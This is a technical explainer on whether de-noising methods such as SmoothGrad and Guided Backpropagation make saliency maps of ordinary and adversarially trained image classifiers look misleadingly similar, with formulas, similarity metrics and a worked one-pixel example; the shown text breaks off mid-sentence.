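# Whether de-noised saliency maps make different image classifiers look alike

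## Saliency maps, de-noising, and what it means for two models to be unrelated

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or a sensitivity map, is an image-sized array of scores for how strongly each pixel influences the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "gazelle" or "goblet". Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap and use it to ask why a classifier gave the answer it did. The simplest saliency maps look like television static, and there are several methods for cleaning them up. Clean maps are easier to read, but they may also be easier to mistake for one another. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that de-noising one classifier's map could bring it closer to the map of another classifier trained with a different procedure. The conclusions a reader can draw from such a resemblance depend on how researchers produce the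 maps, how they measure similarity, and how different the two classifiers really are.

### Class scores and input gradients

The classifiers are neural networks. A neural network multiplies the pixel values of an image by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network labels its example images correctly. The nonlinear function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) = \max(y, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

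The last layer produces one number for each category, the class score $S_c(x)$ for image $x$ and class $c$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. "Class score" can mean either the raw number, known as a logit, or the probability that the network computes from all the logits. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for either meaning, but the methods below usually start from the logit.

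A raw gradient map is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in a gradient map gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone changed by a tiny amount. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toy classifier with two pixels and the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every image. In a real network, the ReLUs make the score nonlinear, so the entries act as coefficients only very close to the image. A colour image has three values per pixel, and one common convention keeps the largest of the three derivatives by absolute value.

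On photographs, such maps scatter bright specks over both object and background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the specks appear because the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They added faint noise to a photograph, moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. All the images along the way looked the same to a person and received the correct label, yet the derivatives for red, green and blue changed significantly. This is unsurprising in a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and ordinary training does not encourage a smooth gradient.

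Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed instead that the noise arises because features irrelevant to the class pass through the ReLUs with positive values and so receive a gradient during backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the specks are accurate and the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Researchers still cite the fluctuation account as the reason for smoothing, for instance in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), but nobody has a ground truth for checking a saliency map of a photograph.

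The noise depends on how the classifier was trained. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered to fool it, which makes it robust, meaning that small pixel changes rarely alter its output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on three image collections and found noisy, diffuse maps for the ordinary models and sparser, sharper maps for the adversarially trained ones. The noise in a raw gradient map therefore at least partly reflects the classifier itself, and a procedure that removes the noise may also remove information about the classifier.

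### SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation

A de-noising method changes or averages gradients so that the map looks cleaner. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $g_i$ is a fresh pattern of Gaussian noise, with an independent value at every pixel. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the sample count $N$. The noise level, usually given as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, controls how much the copies differ from the original image. At zero, the method returns the raw gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that 10 to 20 per cent worked best, though the ideal level varied from image to image. The sample count is the number of maps averaged. They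 saw little change beyond 50, as expected, because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 50 copies to 200 halves it. Practice has changed little since then, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends 5 to 20 per cent noise and about 50 copies.

The formula averages signed gradients, so positive and negative values at a pixel can cancel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this from a variant that takes absolute values before averaging, which prevents cancellation. People often take the absolute value of the finished average for display, but that is a separate step. SmoothGrad has no effect on the two-pixel classifier above because the gradient is the same at every point, so the average of many gradients equals any one of them, as Adebayo and colleagues point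 out. The method changes a map only to the extent that the gradient varies across inputs near the image.

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad to make saliency maps look sharper and more coherent to a human eye, and they conjectured that such maps might also reflect the network's workings better. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images to see whether the highlights fell on the object, and checked whether the map for each class picked out the right object in pictures containing two. They also noticed that networks trained on noisy images gave cleaner maps even before any averaging. They did not test whether SmoothGrad keeps the maps of different classifiers distinguishable.

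Guided Backpropagation intervenes inside the gradient calculation. To compute a gradient, software starts at the class score and works back through the layers to the pixels. At each ReLU it receives a signal $R$ from the layer above, the derivative of the score with respect to that ReLU's output, and it must decide what to pass down. Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU when the network processed the image. In the notation of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, slightly simplified, the signal $T$ that continues downward is

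$$T = \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\, R \quad \text{(ordinary gradient)}$$

$$T = \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\, R \quad \text{(Guided Backpropagation)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Both rules block the signal when the ReLU was off. They part company when the ReLU was on and the incoming signal is negative: with $y = 2$ and $R = -3$, the ordinary rule passes on $-3$ and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0. This deletion happens again at every ReLU layer, so the result is no longer the derivative of the class score. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who introduced the method, call it an "imputed" version of the gradient. The finished map can still contain negative numbers, because the last step back to the pixels multiplies by the first layer's weights and meets no further ReLU. But the method has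 thrown away the signals from units that lower the score, and Wang and colleagues count its inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback.

Springenberg and colleagues had built networks without max-pooling, the usual operation that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. An earlier visualisation technique, the deconvolutional network, relied on the recorded positions of those values and failed to give sharp pictures without them. They developed Guided Backpropagation to replace it. The new method was meant to show which parts of an image excite a particular unit high up in the network, so it made sense to drop whatever would have dampened the unit. Comparing the grounds on which two classifiers reached their decisions is a much more demanding use of the same picture.

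*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats both adding input noise and removing negative gradients as ways of explaining a smoother surrogate instead of the model itself. This is a useful warning about both methods, although they work very differently. Adding noise averages true gradients from neighbouring images, while removing negative gradients alters a single gradient during backpropagation.

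The same experiments include two other methods. One is Gradient times Input, which multiplies each entry of the raw gradient map by the value of the corresponding pixel, $x \odot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The product often looks cleaner than the gradient alone, but it depends directly on the pixel values as well as on the gradient.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

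$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

It is meant for cases of saturation, where a pixel matters a lot to the score but a further small change in that pixel would make no difference.

### Scoring the resemblance of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps look with three kinds of score, and Bansal and colleagues used the same ones. Both teams scaled their gradient-based maps to the range −1 to 1. Bansal and colleagues did this by dividing each map by its largest absolute value.

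Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map from lowest to highest and correlates the two orderings. It equals 1 if the orderings agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and lies near 0 if they are unrelated. It can be computed on the signed values or on their absolute values. If every sign in a map is reversed, the correlation with the original is −1 in the signed version and 1 in the absolute version. Only the signed version therefore distinguishes a pixel that raises the score in both classifiers when brightened from one that raises it in one classifier and lowers it in the other. There is still a case for ignoring signs in photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one call for opposite changes in brightness.

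The correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) compares the outlines in two maps. For each small cell of a map (16 by 16 pixels in the work of Adebayo and colleagues), a histogram records how strongly brightness changes in each direction. The score is the linear correlation between the two maps' histograms. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the derivative of a class score.

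The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from the assessment of picture quality. For two maps $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the means, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to rise and fall together. (These sigmas are unrelated to the noise level in SmoothGrad.) As *Image Thresholding* (2026) explains, the usual practice is to compute the formula in a small window around each pixel and average the results over the whole image. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) breaks the index down into a comparison of brightness, one of contrast and one of structure. The score cannot exceed 1, which identical maps reach, and it can fall below zero.

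The constants $C_1 = (K_1L)^2$ and $C_2 = (K_2L)^2$ keep the fraction stable where a map is nearly blank. $L$ is the range of possible values, and the recommended settings are $K_1 = 0.01$ and $K_2 = 0.03$, with a window 11 pixels wide. For maps that run from −1 to 1, $L$ is 2, so $C_1$ is 0.0004 and $C_2$ is 0.0036. Adebayo and colleagues used a window of 5 pixels, so SSIM values from different studies may not be comparable. Patches that are blank in both maps can also raise the score.

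These numbers mean little without a chance-level score, the similarity that two unrelated maps would get. Adebayo and colleagues compared the raw gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure Gaussian noise and obtained an average SSIM of 0.0003, rank correlations below 0.001 in absolute value and a HOG correlation of about −0.002. Between two fields of uniform noise, the HOG correlation rose to 0.078, while the other scores stayed near zero. Noise is a lenient baseline, though, because real maps of the same photograph may both follow its contours, which noise never does. Two maps can therefore score far above these levels even when their classifiers have learned nothing in common.

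### Degrees of unrelatedness

Bansal and colleagues call their two classifiers "completely different". The classifiers were trained differently, but they have the same design and learned from the same collection of photographs. Other experiments compare models that have far less in common, or slightly more.

| Second classifier | What it shares with the first | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, random weights | Architecture | Everything learned |
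| Same design, shuffled labels | Architecture and training images | The pairing of images with labels |
| Same design, adversarial training | Architecture, source images and labels | Training on perturbed images |
| Same recipe, another random seed | Architecture, data and training method | Chance events such as the starting weights |
| Another architecture | Usually images and labels | The design of the network |

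A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map resembles that of a trained network, the resemblance must come from the image, the architecture, the saliency method or the score. The parameter randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues relies on this reasoning. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes.

Adebayo and colleagues assigned training labels at random and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. The network had memorised its examples and did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, it cannot be showing the features that identify the object in a picture.

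Similarity is harder to interpret from adversarial training onwards, because both models now recognise objects. When both correctly label a photograph of a goblet, they may well depend on some of the same pixels, so high similarity could mean the maps are accurate. This applies even more to two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed, where a low score might be what needs explaining. A different architecture is hard to place on the scale, since it shares the data but not the design. It is still a useful comparison, because agreement across designs cannot come from an identical layout of layers.

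Similarity between the maps of two different models is misleading only when a reader wrongly infers from it that the models share evidence or robustness. High similarity without shared evidence is apparent agreement. Robustness needs separate treatment because two classifiers can depend on the same region of a picture while a faint perturbation fools only one of them. Bansal and colleagues worry most about the inference to robustness, and write of "a false sense of assurance" about it. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to have clean gradient maps even without de-noising, so someone who sees an equally clean map for an ordinary classifier may assume that it is just as robust.

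One can check robustness without saliency maps by perturbing the images and counting each classifier's errors. It is much harder to establish whether the classifiers rely on the same evidence, because nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph a trained network depends on.

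## An ordinary and an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier

Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two standard network designs, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Most of their paper is about how much saliency maps change when a user alters a method's settings. The comparison between models takes up one short section and part of the supplement, and it lacks several controls that a study devoted to the question would need.

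### The four classifiers

The ordinary networks came from PyTorch's public library. The adversarially trained ResNet-50, ResNet-R, came from Engstrom and colleagues (2019). Bansal and colleagues followed the same recipe to train its GoogLeNet counterpart, GoogLeNet-R. During that training, the attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 3.

This training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs and raises it on attacked ones. Bansal and colleagues reported accuracy only on ordinary photographs. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) later measured accuracy under attack in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, using the same distance limit of 3. The two teams share a senior researcher, and the robust networks in the later paper have the same accuracies on ordinary photographs as ResNet-R and GoogLeNet-R, so they are almost certainly the same networks.

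| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.59% | 0.35% |
| ResNet-R | 56.25% | 36.11% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 68.86% | 0.08% |
| GoogLeNet-R | 50.94% | 31.23% |

Bansal and colleagues computed the maps for a random set of 1,735 validation images that all four networks label correctly. The two networks in a pair therefore always give the same label, so the paper's phrase "a different prediction" refers to the same label from another network.

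### Structure in the raw gradient maps of robust classifiers

Even without de-noising, the gradient maps of the two robust networks showed the outlines of objects. In a goblet photograph, the goblet's contour is plainly visible in both maps, while the ordinary networks' maps look like static. Bansal and colleagues then added random noise to each photograph and computed the maps again. For the goblet, the SSIM between the maps with and without added noise was 0.74 for GoogLeNet-R and 0.81 for ResNet-R, against 0.22 and 0.47 for the ordinary versions. Across all the images, the average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. The ratio is so large because the average for the ordinary networks was close to zero. It must have been below 0.03, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

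The paper says this structure was observed "for the first time", which is too strong. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already compared the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found that the adversarially trained networks' maps followed object contours. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) cites three even earlier papers on a related effect, where repeatedly changing an image in the direction of an adversarially trained network's gradient for a class makes the image resemble that class.

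Later work supports the observation. In face-recognition networks, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust networks generally have gradients with more recognisable structure, and that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) reports that robust models' maps for X-rays concentrate on bones and fracture lines. Some researchers now use this property. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for instance, builds on adversarially trained ImageNet networks because their gradients follow the structure of the image.

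The size of the effect varies a good deal. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured how concentrated raw gradient maps are with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. The attacks used in training were much weaker for the photographs, which may account for the difference.

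There is now a partial theory of why these maps become sparse. Let $g$ be the gradient of the class score at some image. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the score by about $g \cdot \delta$, and the worst change that an attacker can cause depends on the limit placed on $\delta$:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

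On the left, the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. On the right, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A network that learns to withstand the attack must keep the corresponding quantity small. Penalising a sum of absolute values is a standard way to push most entries towards zero, but penalising a Euclidean length does not have this effect. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer and a close relative of adversarial training. Its experiments with deeper networks were consistent with the argument, since training against the per-pixel attack made gradient maps sparser on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while training against the Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10 did not.

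GoogLeNet-R was trained to resist the Euclidean attack, so this theory does not explain the outlines in its maps. An earlier account, from *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021), fits it better. They studied the decision boundary, the set of images at which a classifier switches from one label to another, and argued that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so the gradient at a photograph is a better guide to where the nearest boundary lies. On ImageNet, the distance between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for a network trained against Euclidean attacks of size 3, the limit that Bansal and colleagues used.

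However, visible structure in a map is not necessarily evidence for the class in question. Lunk and colleagues computed gradient maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The ordinary network's maps were unstructured noise, but the adversarially trained networks' maps were still sparse and structured. This is only one photograph, and the robust networks were trained against per-pixel attacks, but the result suggests that some of the structure that makes a robust network's map look sensible comes from the picture and would appear for any class. If so, a de-noised map that also followed the picture would resemble the robust network's map for reasons unrelated to the label.

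### Similarity before and after de-noising

The main experiment compares a SmoothGrad map of the ordinary network with the raw gradient map of its robust counterpart. Bansal and colleagues averaged over $N$ = 50, 100, 200, 500 and 800 noisy copies of each photograph, and counted the raw gradient map as $N$ = 0. For the one photograph that the paper uses as its illustration, Bansal and colleagues give these scores:

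| Map of the ordinary ResNet-50 | SSIM with the raw map of ResNet-R | Relative to the raw map |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.5182 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.6674 | 1.29 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 copies | 0.7057 | 1.36 |
| SmoothGrad, 200 copies | 0.7117 | 1.37 |
| SmoothGrad, 500 copies | 0.7374 | 1.42 |
| SmoothGrad, 800 copies | 0.7380 | 1.42 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.7560 | 1.46 |

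About two thirds of the SmoothGrad increase came from the first 50 copies, the number users commonly choose, and going from 500 to 800 added almost nothing. Across all images, SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. SSIM, rank correlation and HOG correlation all trended upward for both network designs. The experiment varied only the number of copies, not the noise level.

With Guided Backpropagation, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNet-R had an average similarity of 0.377, compared with 0.239 for their raw maps. The paper does not specify which similarity score these averages use, but the context suggests SSIM.

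The paper's introduction gives the increase as about 1.5 times, which matches neither result exactly. The increase was 1.4 times for SmoothGrad and 1.58 times for the other method (0.377 divided by 0.239). Since the introduction's figure covers both methods, it is probably a rounded value between the two. If SmoothGrad started from the same average of 0.239, its average would have risen to about 0.33.

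The supplement repeats the exercise with methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Bansal and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients for the ordinary network with Gradient times Input for the robust one. They averaged the Integrated Gradients map over 10, 50 and 100 trials, and used plain Gradient times Input as the starting point. Their formula gives each trial its own baseline image, because a fixed baseline would produce the same map every time. In their example, the SSIM rose from 0.791 to 0.865 with 10 trials and to 0.877 with 100, an overall increase of 11 per cent. The average SSIM over all 1,735 images also rose for both designs.

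This result adds less than it seems to, because both maps in each pair contain the same photograph as a factor, which Bansal and colleagues describe as "a model-independent smoothing filter". The shared photograph probably explains why the example starts as high as 0.79, and makes it hard to know how much of any score comes from the networks.

### What the rise says about the two networks

The paper concludes that de-noising can mislead the user by making the explanations of "two completely different classifiers" substantially more similar. The measured increase in similarity is consistent across designs and scores, and there is no reason to doubt it. It is less clear that the maps become similar enough to be confused with each other, or that the similarity misrepresents the classifiers.

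An average SSIM of 0.377 is still low. Guided Backpropagation raises the average from 0.239, only about 18 per cent of the way to a perfect match. The illustration makes the maps look more alike than they usually become, because its photograph is unusual. The two networks' raw maps for that photograph already have an SSIM of 0.518, which is higher than the average after Guided Backpropagation.

The comparison is also uneven, because Bansal and colleagues de-noised only the ordinary network's map and left the robust network's map raw. Someone comparing two models would normally apply the same method to both. This may not matter much for SmoothGrad, because noise hardly changes a robust network's gradient, so its SmoothGrad map should be close to its raw one. It could matter a great deal for Guided Backpropagation, which would alter both maps in the same way.

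Two comparisons suggest that SmoothGrad leaves a visible difference between the two kinds of network when both maps are smoothed. Elsewhere in their paper, Bansal and colleagues put SmoothGrad maps of both networks side by side and noted that those of the robust networks look sharper and less noisy. Zhang and Zhu had made the same comparison a year earlier on three smaller image collections, with 100 noisy copies and a noise level of 10 per cent. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were much sparser and followed the contours of objects, while those of the ordinary networks remained noisy. Both comparisons were made by eye, so they cannot show whether a similarity score would have gone up. No published study appears to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' comparison or scored it with both maps de-noised.

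The comparison also lacks a chance-level score for the de-noised maps. Raw maps scored 0.239, so de-noising raised the similarity, but we do not know what a de-noised map would score if the ordinary network had learned nothing. Bansal and colleagues knew of the earlier finding that some saliency methods behave rather like edge detectors, yet they did not compare ResNet-R's map with the output of an edge detector or with the Guided Backpropagation map of a network with random weights. If either had scored about 0.377, the result would be evidence about Guided Backpropagation and not about the ordinary ResNet-50.

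Nor is the raw score a firm measure of how different the networks are. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recalls a result of Srinivas and Fleuret (2021): the gradients of an ordinary classifier can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or its accuracy. One way to see this is to add the same function $h(x)$ to the logit of every class. The probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

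$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each logit gains the term $\partial h/\partial x$, which can be anything. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have very different raw gradient maps when the maps are computed from the logits, as in the supplement's formulas. The ordinary ResNet-50 may not contain a large term of this kind, but the possibility makes a low score between raw maps weak evidence that two networks rely on different things. A higher score after de-noising is therefore not automatically an error.

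Some of the similarity could well be real. The networks in each pair share a design and training data, and they agree on every image in the test. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that SmoothGrad, with faint values removed, could sometimes pick out meaningful parts of an object even for a non-robust network, such as the head and neck of a bird. Nourelahi and colleagues found that class activation maps looked alike for ordinary and robust networks on most images. These maps show the regions that matter in a network's last convolutional layer and are not made by cleaning up pixel gradients. They are coarse, but their similarity is what one would expect if both networks attended to the same object.

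The networks nevertheless use that object differently. Zhang and Zhu repainted test images in the style of other pictures, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary network recognised only 7 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly before. The adversarially trained networks recognised between 15 and 21 per cent. Their lower accuracy on clean images cannot explain the difference, because a deliberately undertrained network with accuracy in the same range also recognised only 7 per cent. Adversarial training seems to make a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

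"Completely different" is thus an exaggeration, but the two kinds of network rely on partly different features. A saliency map is poorly suited to revealing this difference because it shows only where the evidence is, and a dog's fur and shape occupy many of the same pixels. Two networks could therefore have similar maps while using different features.

### Mistaking an ordinary classifier for a robust one

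Bansal and colleagues' argument is stronger for robustness. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies almost no images correctly under an attack that ResNet-R withstands on 36 per cent of them, so anyone who thought the ordinary model robust because its map resembled ResNet-R's would be badly wrong. Comparing a de-noised map with a raw one also makes sense here, because a reader who takes a clean SmoothGrad map as a sign of robustness is in effect making that comparison.

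Even without de-noising, a less noisy gradient map does not reliably indicate a more robust network. Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. These kept 69 and 74 per cent accuracy under attack, about twice as much as ResNet-R. In the paper's example, however, ResNet-R, which was trained only on attacked images, had the least noisy gradient maps.

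Bansal and colleagues did not test whether people actually make this mistake. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* provides the closest evidence. It showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network had produced each one. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that they trusted the model's classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, whose maps were cleaner. The study did not show them SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation maps, or ask which networks they thought would survive an attack.

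## What SmoothGrad explains: the gradient of a smoothed classifier

A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier's score. Two classifiers can have almost the same blurred score even if one is much easier to fool. Blurring can also reveal a difference between classifiers that is hidden in the raw gradients.

### Averaging gradients and averaging scores

Let $g$ again be the noise that SmoothGrad adds, and let the smoothed score be the average score over all noisy copies of the image:

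$$S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[S_c(x+g)\right]$$

To find its gradient, change pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$. The change in the average score is the average of the changes:

$$\frac{S_{c,\sigma}(x+he_i) - S_{c,\sigma}(x)}{h} = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{S_c(x+g+he_i) - S_c(x+g)}{h}\right]$$

Here $e_i$ is an image with 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $h$ shrinks, the fraction on the right tends to the ordinary derivative at the noisy copy. If the limit can move inside the average, then

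$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[M_c(x+g)\right]$$

The signed SmoothGrad average converges to the right-hand side as the number of copies $N$ grows. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) derives the same identity for a smoothed loss, showing that blurring a function and then taking its gradient gives the same result as taking the gradient and then blurring it.

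Sarpong and Commey require the score to be locally integrable, meaning that its average over any bounded region is finite, and its gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. The score must also have no jumps. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at some brightness and was flat on both sides, its gradient would be zero on both sides, so SmoothGrad would return zero even though the blurred score would rise steadily. The logits of a ReLU network meet these conditions because they are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces, but a classifier that first rounded its pixel values would not, because rounding makes the score jump.

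Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used a result called Stein's lemma to write the limit without any gradients:

$$\frac{\partial S_{c,\sigma}(x)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(S_c(x+g),\, g_i\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

A pixel gets a high value if the class score tends to be higher on the copies in which the noise brightened that pixel. These values are also the slopes of the linear model that best fits the scores of the noisy copies. A version of LIME, which explains a classifier by fitting a simple model to its outputs on altered inputs, computes exactly these slopes. Two networks that give the same scores to noisy copies therefore have the same SmoothGrad map in the limit of many copies, even if their internal workings are very different.

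The identity holds only for signed gradients. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 10 on half of the noisy copies and −10 on the other half. The signed average is 0, which is the correct derivative of the smoothed score because the rises and falls cancel. The average of the absolute values is 10. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the absolute-value variant is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking the absolute value after averaging does less harm because it only removes the sign of a true gradient.

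### Three classifiers with one pixel

Consider three classifiers, A, B and C, whose input is a single number $x$:

$$S_A = x + 0.2\sin(50x), \qquad S_B = x, \qquad S_C = -x + 0.2\sin(50x)$$

Their gradients are $1 + 10\cos(50x)$, $1$ and $-1 + 10\cos(50x)$. A and B rise at the same overall rate, but A has ripples. The ripples are only 0.2 high, yet they are so narrow that A's gradient swings between −9 and 11. Gaussian noise shrinks such a ripple without changing its width:

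$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\cos(50(x+g))\right] = e^{-50^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(50x)$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. At $x = 0$ the smoothed gradients are:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 7.07 | 1 | 5.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 1 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 | −1.00 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the maps of A and B agree to four decimal places. But suppose each classifier changes its label when the score falls by 0.1 from its value at $x = 0$. Changing B's label then takes a step of 0.1, while changing A's takes a step of only 0.0094. So B is about ten times as robust as A, even though their maps match.

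The match reflects a real similarity, because A and B rise at the same rate over distances much longer than a ripple. But A's ripples are also real, and smoothing them away removes the evidence that A is fragile.

Smoothing has the opposite effect on A and C. Their raw gradients at zero, 11 and 9, look alike because the same ripple dominates both. Their smoothed gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly shows that a substantial increase in $x$ tends to raise A's score and lower C's. The example extends to images if each score is a sum of such terms, one per pixel. The raw maps of A and C then differ by 2 at every pixel and correlate perfectly, while their smoothed maps have opposite signs everywhere. Displaying absolute values would hide the difference in sign.

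Taking absolute values of the gradients before averaging, so that opposite signs can't cancel, groups the classifiers differently. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it gives about 6.4 for both A and C, and 1 for B. This separates the fragile classifiers from the stable one but loses the direction of the effect. VarGrad, a method from Adebayo and colleagues that takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, gives 50 for both A and C, and 0 for B. A researcher could compute this variance from the same noisy copies, with almost no extra computation, to check whether SmoothGrad had smoothed away a sign of fragility.

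### The number of copies and the noise level

At a fixed $\sigma$, the average over $N$ copies is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gradient for any $N$, so extra copies only reduce its scatter. For A at $\sigma = 0.1$, the gradient at a random copy has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The average scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.0 for 50 copies and 0.25 for 800. B's gradient does not vary, so its average has no scatter. More copies therefore bring A's estimated map closer to B's, although neither classifier has changed.

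A similar effect appears when researchers compare a SmoothGrad map with a fixed map $r$, such as the raw map of another network. Let $m$ be the limit of the SmoothGrad map, $s^2$ its variance across pixels, and $v$ the typical variance of a pixel's gradient across noisy copies. If the sampling errors are unrelated to $r$, then approximately

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{M}_c, r) \approx \frac{\mathrm{corr}(m, r)}{\sqrt{1 + v/(N s^2)}}$$

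As $N$ grows, the correlation moves away from zero towards $\mathrm{corr}(m, r)$, rising if the two maps are positively related and falling if they are negatively related. SSIM also has the variances of both maps in its denominator, so sampling error should lower it in a similar way.

The rise that Bansal and colleagues found between 50 and 800 copies is therefore what we would expect as estimates of one fixed map improve. Their first step, from the raw map to 50 copies, is different because it also raises $\sigma$ from zero to a positive value, which changes the function whose gradient the map shows. To compare the two networks, we need the level at which the scores flatten out. That level depends on $\sigma$, which they did not vary. The same applies to SmoothGrad maps of networks that differ only in the random seed used for training.

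A second SmoothGrad map of the same network, made with fresh noise, provides an estimate of the sampling error. The correlation between the two maps is about $1/(1 + v/(Ns^2))$. Dividing the first map's correlation with the other network's map by the square root of this value estimates what that correlation would be at unlimited $N$.

Agarwal and colleagues proved a guarantee on the number of copies. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the map lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its limit if

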